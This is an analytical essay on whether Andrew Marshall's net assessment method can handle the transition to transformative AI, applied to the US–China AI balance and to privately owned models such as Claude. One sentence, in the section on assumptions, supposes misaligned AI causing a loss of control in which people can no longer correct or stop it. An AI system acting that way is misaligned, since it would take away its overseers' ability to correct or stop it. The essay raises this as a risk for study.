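# Whether net assessment methods can handle the transition to transformative AI

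## What net assessment is, and what it assumes

Net assessment is a comparison of rivals in a long competition. The analyst weighs both sides' strengths, weaknesses and interactions together to diagnose problems and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, an American economist, worked the method out at the White House and the Pentagon in the early 1970s, and until the Cold War ended its main subject was the military rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments now face a contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies are trying to build AGI, and it might escape their control. It may arrive well within the twenty years or more that net assessors like to look ahead. Can a method built for the Soviet–American rivalry help governments understand this contest?

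### Marshall's definition

The usual starting point is the memorandum "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments", which Marshall wrote on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, quotes its description of a net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. Marshall wanted the comparison to include doctrine, training, logistics and the likely performance of forces in different settings. He also wanted it to cover how each side designs and buys its equipment, because those habits drive cost and delay. He ruled out recommendations on how large the forces should be or how to structure them.

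The memorandum's date is uncertain. Watts gives August 16, 1972. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, cites a copy in the Digital National Security Archive and gives April 10, 1973. In March 1973 Marshall sent Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a chronology of the effort to get assessments started, which survives in the file of Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973). The chronology begins on August 1, 1972 and has no entry for August 16. But Marshall also enclosed a paper that Kissinger had received before, so the same text may have been circulated twice under different dates, though this is a guess. The idea goes back to at least April 1972, when Marshall asked in a memorandum for diagnosis instead of recommended actions.

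In *Net Assessment* (2006), the Yale professor Paul Bracken compares the "net" in net assessment to the "net" in "net profit". A business subtracts its costs from its revenue, and an assessor likewise sets the actions of "Red" (the opponent) against those of "Blue" (one's own side) to get an overall picture. These actions include both official plans and bureaucratic habits that nobody approved as strategy.

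Net assessment is diagnostic in that it describes the state and direction of a competition without forecasting its outcome or prescribing a policy. Marshall's questions in 1972 were whether there was a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what was causing it. The government adopted this diagnostic role a year later, when President Nixon approved the recommendations of an interagency group under Marshall. The group had concluded that net assessment was mainly for "diagnosis", by which it meant clarifying and ordering emerging security problems and opportunities. Kissinger told the departments of Nixon's approval in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*.

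Not everyone thinks the rule against recommendations held. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* argues that Marshall had a consistent policy agenda, which was that the United States should prepare for a long rivalry with the Soviet Union and be ready to use force to win. The criticism is partly right, because whoever decides that a relationship is a long competition, and then assesses it as one, has already made a policy judgment. Still, two people can agree that a rivalry exists and disagree about nearly everything to do with conducting it, so the rule does keep some policy judgments out of the assessment.

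The institution behind the method is the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office that dates from October 1973. Nixon's intelligence reform of November 1971 called for a net assessment group at the NSC. Within weeks, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, created a rival post in the Pentagon, but he left it empty. Marshall, who had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, ran the NSC group with a secretary and a couple of military officers. When James Schlesinger, a close friend from RAND, became defence secretary in 1973, he moved Marshall, the staff and the function to the Pentagon. From then on, the office worked mainly for the secretary of defence. Marshall stayed until January 2015. The Pentagon closed the office in March 2025 and restored it that October on a smaller budget.

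Many of the assessments remain secret, so outsiders depend heavily on people who were close to the office. Watts served two tours there under Marshall. According to The National Interest, his publisher, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, at one time got about 40 percent of its budget from ONA. Bracken worked with net assessment practitioners for many years. Their accounts may well be right, but they are friendly to the method. Even admirers struggled to define it, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) recalled that many people simply defined net assessment as "what Andy Marshall does".

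### Bracken's six perspectives

Bracken tries to do better than that in his article. He treats net assessment as a practice, like running a business, made up of skills that people can improve. He sorts those skills under six ways of looking at a problem.

The most basic part of net assessment is the study of strategic interaction, meaning what each side does in light of what the other does. Bracken thinks game theory has never been all that useful for this, because the players are sprawling organisations that divide a big problem among departments and often fail to put the pieces back together. In the 1950s, for example, RAND analysts badly overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. The engines of the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. A handful of intelligence officials knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from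 telling RAND. Pentagon readers of the RAND studies had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Looking at a long time span reveals changes that people miss from day to day. Washington focuses on the news cycle and the four or eight years of a presidency, and some important changes are too slow to notice on either timescale. Bracken notes that China's forces changed little from one year to the next, yet the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan grew from almost none to more than 800 over the two decades to 2006. Perceptions of power lag behind such shifts. In an October 1941 book, the journalist John Gunther called Britain the strongest military power in Asia, based on interviews with leaders across the region. Within a few months, Britain was plainly a distant third.

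There are also important questions that nobody has asked. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official objected, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. Bracken uses the story to argue that large organisations often fail to make an estimate at all, which is a failure of imagination, whereas a wrong estimate is a failure of method.

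Bureaucratic behaviour matters because governments rarely optimise. Soviet design bureaus with political clout or prestige got more than their share of the defence budget, so analysts who looked for a clever anti-American purpose behind every weapon were misled. The essay *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, which applies net assessment to technology races, describes a case of the same mistake. RAND analysts once predicted that the Soviets would base their bombers deep inland along the Trans-Siberian Railway, which made sense in theory. They gave too little weight to the exposed runways the Soviets had already built near the border, when their aircraft had shorter range, and to the likelihood that the air force would keep using them.

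In this literature, an asymmetry is a lasting difference in how rivals are organised, equipped or motivated that gives one an advantage or a weakness. Bracken gives the example of General Motors, which in the 1970s studied Ford and Chrysler, companies that used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. Its real competition was Toyota and Nissan, which handled inventory and production in a fundamentally different way, and General Motors lost market share to them for thirty years.

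Bracken's last point is that a strategy has many parts, which have to work together. "A strong military second to none" is hard to disagree with but doesn't specify who gets what, how the forces would fight, or whether a given ally is a help or a burden. The net assessor leaves the choice of strategy to the policymaker but can point out when a proposed strategy lacks the people, organisation or technology it would need. A strategy also has to deal with more than head-to-head rivalry, since access to energy or influence over a region may matter as much.

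### What it is not

An intelligence estimate describes the other side. Even an accurate estimate of Soviet tanks doesn't show whether NATO has a problem, because that also depends on NATO's forces. Skypek therefore names two features that distinguish net assessment from other defence analysis, the joint analysis of Red and Blue and diagnosis. Comparing the two sides' totals is not enough either. In a 1966 RAND paper, Marshall gave the example of Germany's victory over France and Britain in 1940. The two sides' forces were roughly equal, but Germany won decisively because it had found better ways of using its forces.

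Systems analysis, the dominant method at RAND and in the Pentagon of the 1960s, looks for the cheapest way of doing a specified job. It needs a well-structured problem and an agreed measure of success, and the measure is the hard part to choose. RAND's economists called this "the criterion problem", and Watts argues that it has no general solution. One of his cases is the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic. He sides with later work that finds the submarines never came close to cutting Britain off, although many historians have thought they did. Germany looked close to succeeding if judged by monthly losses, since its submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping in November 1942. Marshall also complained to Schlesinger in August 1973 that systems analysts tended to invent opponents, who had none of the troubles a real opponent would have.

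Net assessment is harder to distinguish from forecasting, because extending a trend line for twenty years is already a kind of forecast. Forecasters put a date or a probability on an outcome, while net assessors extend long trends into several scenarios, typically over twenty to twenty-five years by Skypek's account, and use war games to see how the competition might shift in each, without committing to one. Bracken also openly defends a modest kind of prediction, arguing that people can get many things right just by thinking about them a little.

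### AGI, and where AI stands

AGI is defined by a level of ability, while transformative AI is defined by having effects on the economy, science and power comparable to those of the industrial revolution. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. A system might remake whole industries while still failing at some things that people find easy, and a system that matched people at everything might take years to spread. A net assessor would probably do better to watch the effects, since they would change the standing of rivals.

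As of December 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind the American ones. The leading companies also keep stronger models in-house, so part of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is out of public view. Techniques for making these systems act as their developers intend are still imperfect.

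### Four assumptions that AGI strains

Nothing in Bracken's six perspectives depends on the Soviet Union, which is some reason for optimism about applying them to the transition to transformative AI. But Cold War assessors could take some things for granted that may not hold during this transition.

Net assessors assumed that the competitors were states. Skypek's definition covers long-term political-military competitions "in which states engage". This is probably the easiest assumption to drop. Bracken applies the same thinking to car makers and suggests trying it on a terrorist cell or a defence contractor. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* extends it to AI companies, with questions about what their internal teams want, how they make decisions and which internal coalitions have influence. It is harder to deal with overlapping levels of competition. An American AI company competes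 with other American companies and is also part of the American side against China. General Motors watched the wrong rival for years, and an assessor of AI could make the same mistake by deciding too early which of these contests matters.

Cold War assessors also assumed that the state commanded the forces they were counting. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973), which ordered the first national net assessment, asked what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable military forces. Watts lists the main balances of the 1970s (quantitative and qualitative comparisons of two sides in one area of competition) as covering nuclear forces, Central Europe, the maritime competition and military investment. Governments owned these forces and could order them to move. Companies own the leading AI models and employ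 the people who build them, and it is far from clear how much of that a government could direct, or how fast. Assessors also face a new form of the bomber problem of the 1950s, when a few officials in Washington had the missing facts about Red. Some of the facts now missing are about Blue and are held by private firms.

The vocabulary of net assessment is built around two sides. A basic war game has a Red team, a Blue team and a neutral Control team. The method can accommodate more players. Skypek allows for balances among more than two forces, and the Cold War assessments compared whole alliances. But all of those players were human institutions with budgets and histories. Misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would be a different kind of party. If it led to a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system,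 Red and Blue could both lose, and a calculation that only compares the two sides does not account for that outcome.

The last assumption is that the competition goes on long enough for slow analysis to be useful. Net assessment has been very slow. Marshall's group proposed a first set of studies on August 1, 1972. The defence secretary objected, and Kissinger preferred to wait until after the November election. In a March 1973 memorandum, preserved in the Kissinger file, Marshall suggested that the NSC give up if nothing began within a couple of months. The order for the first study came on September 1, 1973, thirteen months after the proposal. According to Watts, ONA did not begin issuing its lengthy assessments until 1978. Watts adds that Marshall compared writing one to writing a doctoral dissertation and refused to supply a formula.

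Slow assessments were tolerable against the Soviet Union, because the design bureaus and their habits would still be there when the assessment came out. But AI companies replace their best models within months. Some things that matter in an AI competition change more slowly, such as power supply, the training of engineers and the habits of ministries, and slow assessments of those could stay useful. For what changes quickly, *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* calls for faster ways of reaching an all-things-considered view. It also warns that as analysts move closer to giving near-term advice, they move closer to the political fight for influence, and their work becomes easier to politicise.

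## How an assessment is built, tried on the US–China AI competition

Marshall gave his staff no formula, but he sent them an outline in November 1976. In Watts's reconstruction, based on that memorandum and later ONA papers, an assessment starts with the state of the competition, judged against what each side wants. It then covers long-term trends and asymmetries, followed by the main uncertainties, and ends with the problems or opportunities the secretary of defence ought to know about.

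To fill in that outline, an analyst has to frame the competition, choose measures, gather comparable trends on both sides, look for asymmetries, test them in scenarios and war games, and state the issues for leaders. The US–China AI competition is a good test case because close observers already disagree about who is ahead.

### Framing the competition

The assessor starts with objectives, and American objectives were often the harder ones to identify. Everyone agreed that the United States wanted to deter nuclear war, but it was much less clear what else it hoped to gain from the nuclear competition.

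AI raises the same difficulty. A government might want its companies to reach AGI first, its factories to make the best use of AI, its armed forces to gain an edge, or the rest of the world to run on its software. A country could lead on one of these and trail on the others. For this example, a workable question is which country could get more economic, scientific and military use out of AI over the next ten years, in peacetime and in a crisis. The assessment should treat China's aims as uncertain. According to Watts, interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War showed that American observers had often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness.

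Framing also means deciding who is on each side. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, warned against simply adding up the forces of an alliance, because its members train differently and may want different things when a crisis comes. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines. Whether those factories count as Blue depends on the crisis. Even a model's nationality can be awkward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the United Kingdom in the country column for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, although an American company owns Google DeepMind. (How far either government can direct its AI companies is a separate problem.)

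### Why counting things is not enough

The easiest next step is to count what each side has, but Marshall distrusted such counts. In the 1966 paper he called the usual tables of men and weapons an "evasion of the problem", because they leave out whether one country's forces could deal with another's. That depends on geography, bases and supply as well as numbers. It also depends on human error and bad doctrine, which analysts leave out of most calculations by assuming that both sides handle their forces equally well. Marshall was not even sure that military power is transitive. A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

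He also objected to statements that American forces had become more powerful since 1960 if nobody had checked how much the other side's forces had grown. For example, in its 1978 assessment of the European balance, which Watts reproduces in part, ONA scored the ground forces in Central Europe, giving different weights to different weapons. NATO's score rose by 42 percent between 1965 and 1977, but the Warsaw Pact's rose faster, so the Pact's advantage grew from 1.5:1 to 1.85:1.

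One of the few measures Marshall found interesting was a set of lines on a map of Asia. Each line marked how far inland a country could supply a fixed number of military units, given the roads, railways and ports. The American and Chinese lines met rather far inland, contrary to what many people assumed. An AI version might estimate how many copies of a capable model each country could keep running on a particular job, such as defending its networks, with the chips and electricity it could count on in a crisis. That would be hard to calculate, but it would measure power better than a count of chips does.

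Watts thinks that RAND's criterion problem has no general solution because the right measure depends on the goal, the other possible uses of the resources, the quality of the data, the politics around the analysis and the time available, all of which vary from case to case. He admits that he can't prove this and instead gives many examples, including the nuclear balance. In 1956 the United States had 35 strategic launchers (bombers and long-range missiles) for every Soviet one. By 1970 the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, with 1.1 launchers for each American one, but the United States still had 2.7 times as many warheads on its launchers.

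But a subjective judgment need not be arbitrary. In 1973 the CIA's economists estimated that the Soviet military took 6 or 7 percent of the country's output, about the same share as in the United States. Marshall and Schlesinger noticed that this conflicted with two widely held beliefs: that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, and that the Soviet military was outspending the American military. If both were true, the Soviet share had to be roughly double the CIA's figure, or at least 12 percent. The military's share of output was a good measure because it bore on how long the Soviet Union could keep competing, but it was hard to estimate. By 1987 Marshall's estimate was 20 to 30 percent, and in 2001 he raised it to between 35 and 50. The official estimates stayed lower.

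### A skeleton balance

An outline of the AI balance might have the following rows.

| Measure | United States | China | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity in identified AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | United States |
| Supply of advanced AI chips | leading designs, made mostly in Taiwan | less advanced chips, made at home in smaller numbers | United States, if Taiwan counts as Blue |
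| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 terawatt-hours | about 10,000 terawatt-hours | China |
| Best public model, 2026 | in front | some months behind | United States |
| Best downloadable model, 2026 | behind | in front | China |
| Where leading researchers work, 2022 | 42% | 28% | United States |
| Where leading researchers took their first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% | China |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 | China |
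| Military use of AI | no comparable public count | no comparable public count | unclear |

Each country leads on four rows, but this count means very little, because splitting the robot row by industry would put China ahead.

Some rows are also weaker than they look. The compute shares cover only the clusters that outside researchers could identify, a small part of the world's total. The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at people with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Many of them have probably moved in the four years since. The robot numbers come from the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those machines don't run anything like a frontier model, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to how readily Chinese industry takes up automation. The military row is the most important gap, and budgets would not fill it, for the reason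 Marshall gave in 1966. An assessor would want to know whether AI helps one side's forces find targets, move supplies or repair equipment faster than the other's in a particular fight.

An assessor wants each row to cover ten years or more, because the current level and the trend can favor different countries. On electricity, both favor China, which added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added around 50.

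Whether the gap in model performance is growing depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If Chinese developers had stayed the same number of months behind throughout, the gap in index points would still have nearly doubled. Small gaps may also not be real, because the scores are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, but Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

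Public models are also an incomplete sample. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December 2026, identifies three unreleased models on the company's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A comparison of public models would therefore understate Anthropic's position. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

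### Why training compute misleads

Many people would like to replace most of the table with one number, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is easy to compare across countries, and lawmakers have used it to decide which models to regulate, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The Anthropic data undercut this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Outside estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high. An assessor who ranked models by estimated compute would therefore have relied on inaccurate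 figures, and would have missed much of what was driving progress even if the figures had been correct.

Kaplan was mainly answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lower is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on a capability index that Anthropic runs internally. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had clearly the best loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according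 to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

The two kinds of measure can also diverge over time. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

All of this evidence calls for caution, partly because Anthropic chose the index and published the data while arguing with a competitor. Each company measures loss on its own text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable between companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, the figure may not apply to them. The claim also covers only "most" models.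 Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains one reason. Some algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work like this, the side with more compute gains more from the same idea.

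For the US–China balance, I'd expect the sensible response to be keeping the compute row and changing what goes in it.

The size of the largest training run is a poor measure of a country's position in the competition. Better measures are the total compute available for experiments and for running finished models, and how companies divide it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that division, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. A lead in chips also guarantees less if training a frontier model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, because a country with a modest stock of chips can then train one, provided that its researchers find the right algorithms.

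### The bombers that were not in Siberia

Trends result from what organisations do, so an assessor extending a trend has to guess what those organisations will do next. The standard example of how this can go wrong is RAND's mistaken forecast that the Soviets would base their bombers along the Trans-Siberian Railway. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015) explains how three social scientists reached that forecast in August 1954. They considered distances (to targets, good entry points, enemy airpower and supplies), then weather and terrain.

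*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered much the same distances for American bombers. In effect, the forecast described where RAND would have put the Soviet bases if it had run the Soviet air force and started from scratch.

Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus asked the forecasters why March Air Force Base was located where it was in California. The American military had chosen its base locations in the 1920s, when aircraft had short ranges and the job was defending the border. Soviet bases might well have a similar history. Most of the forecasters were not persuaded. Marshall and Loftus had access to intercepted Soviet communications, but secrecy rules kept them from sharing what they knew.

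They drew a related lesson from the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when its use of concrete was better evidence of its priorities than its doctrine was. The doctrine played down nuclear weapons, but Schutte reports that nearly half of the concrete poured in the country was going into nuclear and missile programmes, even though building materials were scarce.

An analyst could make both mistakes with China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for the use of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The analyst might picture China as a single planner and extrapolate from those targets. It would be better to ask who reports the adoption figures, whether local officials gain from reporting high ones, and what factories actually buy. Chinese organisations also have conflicting aims. In 2025, for example, regulators pressed technology companies to stop buying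 some Nvidia chips that the companies wanted. On the Blue side, AI companies, electricity utilities, local planning boards and the Pentagon also lack a common plan.

### Finding asymmetries and testing them

Marshall complained of a "symmetry syndrome" in military planning. If the opponent bought bombers, planners wanted more bombers, even where air defences would have been more useful. Matching the opponent let them avoid calculating how a fight would go, which was uncertain. AI analysts make a similar mistake when they compare only the best American model with the best Chinese one.

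The table suggests that the United States has the chips but may struggle to power them, while China has the power but is short of chips, partly because of American export controls. More generating capacity would therefore help the United States more than China, and more chips would help China more. The researcher figures show that the United States also benefits from people who studied in China, an advantage that lasts as long as they want to come and can get visas.

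The United States and China may also disagree about what matters. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. The Soviet delegates thought any surprise attack would require moving ground forces forward, so they wanted inspectors in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other, but Marshall thought the West could at least have offered a trade that let each side monitor what it feared. If American leaders care most about frontier models and Chinese leaders care most about using AI throughout industry, both could believe their own country is winning.

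Scenarios show which asymmetries would count, and when:

- A blockade stops chip shipments from Taiwan. The United States keeps a large stock of installed chips but loses most of its new supply, while Chinese factories go on making their less advanced ones. The American lead then lasts about as long as the installed chips stay useful.
- Better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to match a given model. Electricity, engineers and industrial adoption matter more, and China gains ground.
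- AI takes over most AI research. Compute for experiments and unreleased models matter most, which favours the leading American companies, though perhaps only one or two of them.

War games add people making decisions against each other, but players are known to manage their side more efficiently than real governments do. RAND ran a planning game in which Red and Blue players built up their forces year by year under budget limits. According to Marshall, the players scrapped ineffective weapons unusually fast and followed a single coherent policy, so their forces looked nothing like the messy ones that real governments have. A single Red player in an AI game would probably run China too well in the same way. It would help to split Red into a ministry, a province, a chip maker and an AI company, each with its own budget and something to lose, and Blue needs to be split up too.

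### Stating the issues

For the last part of the outline, Watts speaks of just two or three problems or opportunities, chosen early enough for the secretary of defence to act on them. The European trend shows how this could work. The Warsaw Pact's growing advantage in ground forces worried William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, and in 1977 he began a programme to offset it with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and better surveillance.

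An assessor working from the skeleton above might tell leaders that a shortage of electricity could waste part of the American lead in chips, that the lead depends on factories a short distance from China, and that the government can't measure the gap properly without knowing what companies have built but not released. The assessor would leave the leaders to decide whether to subsidise power stations or require companies to disclose their models.

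None of these statements is very precise, but Marshall probably would not have minded. His years at RAND had convinced him that mediocre answers to good questions are worth more than splendid answers to poor ones, as Schutte puts it.

### Can anyone check the judgment?

If the choice of measures is subjective and the answers are mediocre, it may be hard to tell when an assessment is wrong. Scholars debated this problem in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989, using NATO's chances in a conventional war as the test case.

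Analysts on one side used explicit models or rules. Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, modelled an armoured breakthrough. His model compared the forces each side would need, as losses mounted and the front grew longer, with the forces it could bring up in time. Joshua Epstein's model let commanders give up ground to reduce their losses. John Mearsheimer relied more on the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs a local advantage of about three to one. All three were fairly optimistic about NATO.

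Eliot Cohen, who had served in Marshall's office, attacked them in "Toward Better Net Assessment" in the summer of 1988. Cohen argued that their optimism rested on poor data and on generous assumptions about how quickly and cohesively NATO would react to warning, and that they neglected Soviet doctrine, surprise and much else that decides real campaigns. Cohen thought a good assessment required deep knowledge of the opponent and of military history, which equations could not replace.

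Mearsheimer and Posen replied in the spring of 1989, complaining mainly that Cohen offered no method that another analyst could follow. A model's assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change them and see how the result changes. Cohen answered that assumptions can be explicit and still wrong, and that precise outputs make people forget this. In the same issue, Epstein attacked the three-to-one rule and Mearsheimer defended it, so explicit methods had not brought the modellers into agreement.

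I think it is fair to say that both sides were right about the other's weakness.

 

Cohen was right that the factors hardest to model may decide the outcome, and the modellers were right that a judgment nobody can reproduce is hard to correct. Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, was more pessimistic about NATO than the modellers but shared their impatience with vagueness, dismissing remarks such as "I think the balance is better than other people think" as "analytically without content". The war never happened, so there was no outcome to settle the argument.

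AI assessors are better placed because they can check some of their judgments within a year or two. Suppose an assessor thinks Chinese developers are behind because they are short of chips. Then their lag should grow if frontier research starts to need much more compute, and shrink if they get more chips. The assessor can write down that prediction in advance, including how and when the lag will be measured. But judgments about a blockade, or about which army would use AI better in a war, will remain as hard to check as Cohen's were.

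## Counting privately developed AI in a national balance

In the skeleton balance, the United States has most of the identified AI computing capacity and the best public models, but private companies own nearly all of these assets. The government therefore has less control over them than an army has over its tanks. It may not know that a frontier model exists, and its contract with the company may prohibit the use it has in mind. The company decides when to train the next model, and a rival can learn a good deal from the current one by becoming a customer and asking it questions.

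Before counting a company's AI as a US capability, an assessor should ask whether the government knows what the company has, is allowed to use it, can set the pace of development, and can keep rivals from getting the same thing.

### Knowing what exists

RAND overestimated the Soviet bombers of the 1950s because nobody had told its analysts about the faulty engines. Bracken points out that officials who overestimated Soviet strength also misjudged how much risk the United States was running. He doesn't expect the White House to catch such errors, since its staff mostly coordinate the bureaucracy from day to day.

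The facts about the engines were at least inside the government, so a senior official could have cleared a few RAND analysts to see them. When a company holds the missing facts, the government depends on the company to recognize that they matter and share them.

This is roughly what happened with cryptography in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted officials about what to make public and when, and kept their methods secret.

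Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The advisory mentions disclosures by AI companies as a reason, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move.

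An assessor who looked only at released models would have missed all this. Unlike RAND, which overrated the Soviet side, this assessor would have underrated the American side, because an intelligence service could make good use of such a discovery. But the discovery also exposes an American weakness, because American banks and agencies rely on widely used cryptography too. The American advantage may also be short-lived. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could, and the joint statement includes a reminder that labs outside the United States do research too.

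The government learned of the weaknesses because the companies had chosen to test for this ability, understood the results and decided to report them. The companies say they reported promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long the companies knew before the government did.

The US government has some other ways to find out what companies have, though most are voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) describes a framework that followed an executive order in June 2026, under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Because the testing is tied to release, it could miss a model that a company keeps for its own use.

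In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They would see unreleased models, but they don't necessarily report to the government (METR, which has seen internal Anthropic data, is an independent organisation). A government assessor would therefore still need a way to learn what they find.

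Officials also have to understand the models they know about. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. They think the Pentagon lacks the staff and infrastructure to evaluate the models properly in that time. An assessor could therefore have a complete list of models and still know little about how they would perform in a war.

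### Permission to use it

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

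Those phrases come from the appeals court opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion and the events that followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

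Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a government response that went well beyond ending a contract. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic products removed within 180 days.

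The litigation is confusing because the Pentagon relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged a designation under one statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) in the appeals court in Washington, while a separate case in California concerned another (10 U.S.C. § 3252) (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic won in California, where Lin wrote of the government's justification that "The record is slim." It lost in Washington on September 25, when the appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

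Meanwhile the military was relying heavily on the model. The war on Iran began on February 28, the day after the first measures against Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry report that the American command for the Middle East used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. With it, the command generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure measures how much the command used the system, but an assessor would also want to know how many of the targets were correct.

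Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of an essential tool reserves control over its lawful uses. This worry is reasonable, since a planner can't count on a tool if its maker might object halfway through a campaign. But the two prohibitions would have ruled out only two kinds of use, and the Pentagon lost the others through its own response. An assessor therefore has to treat access as something either the supplier or the government can end.

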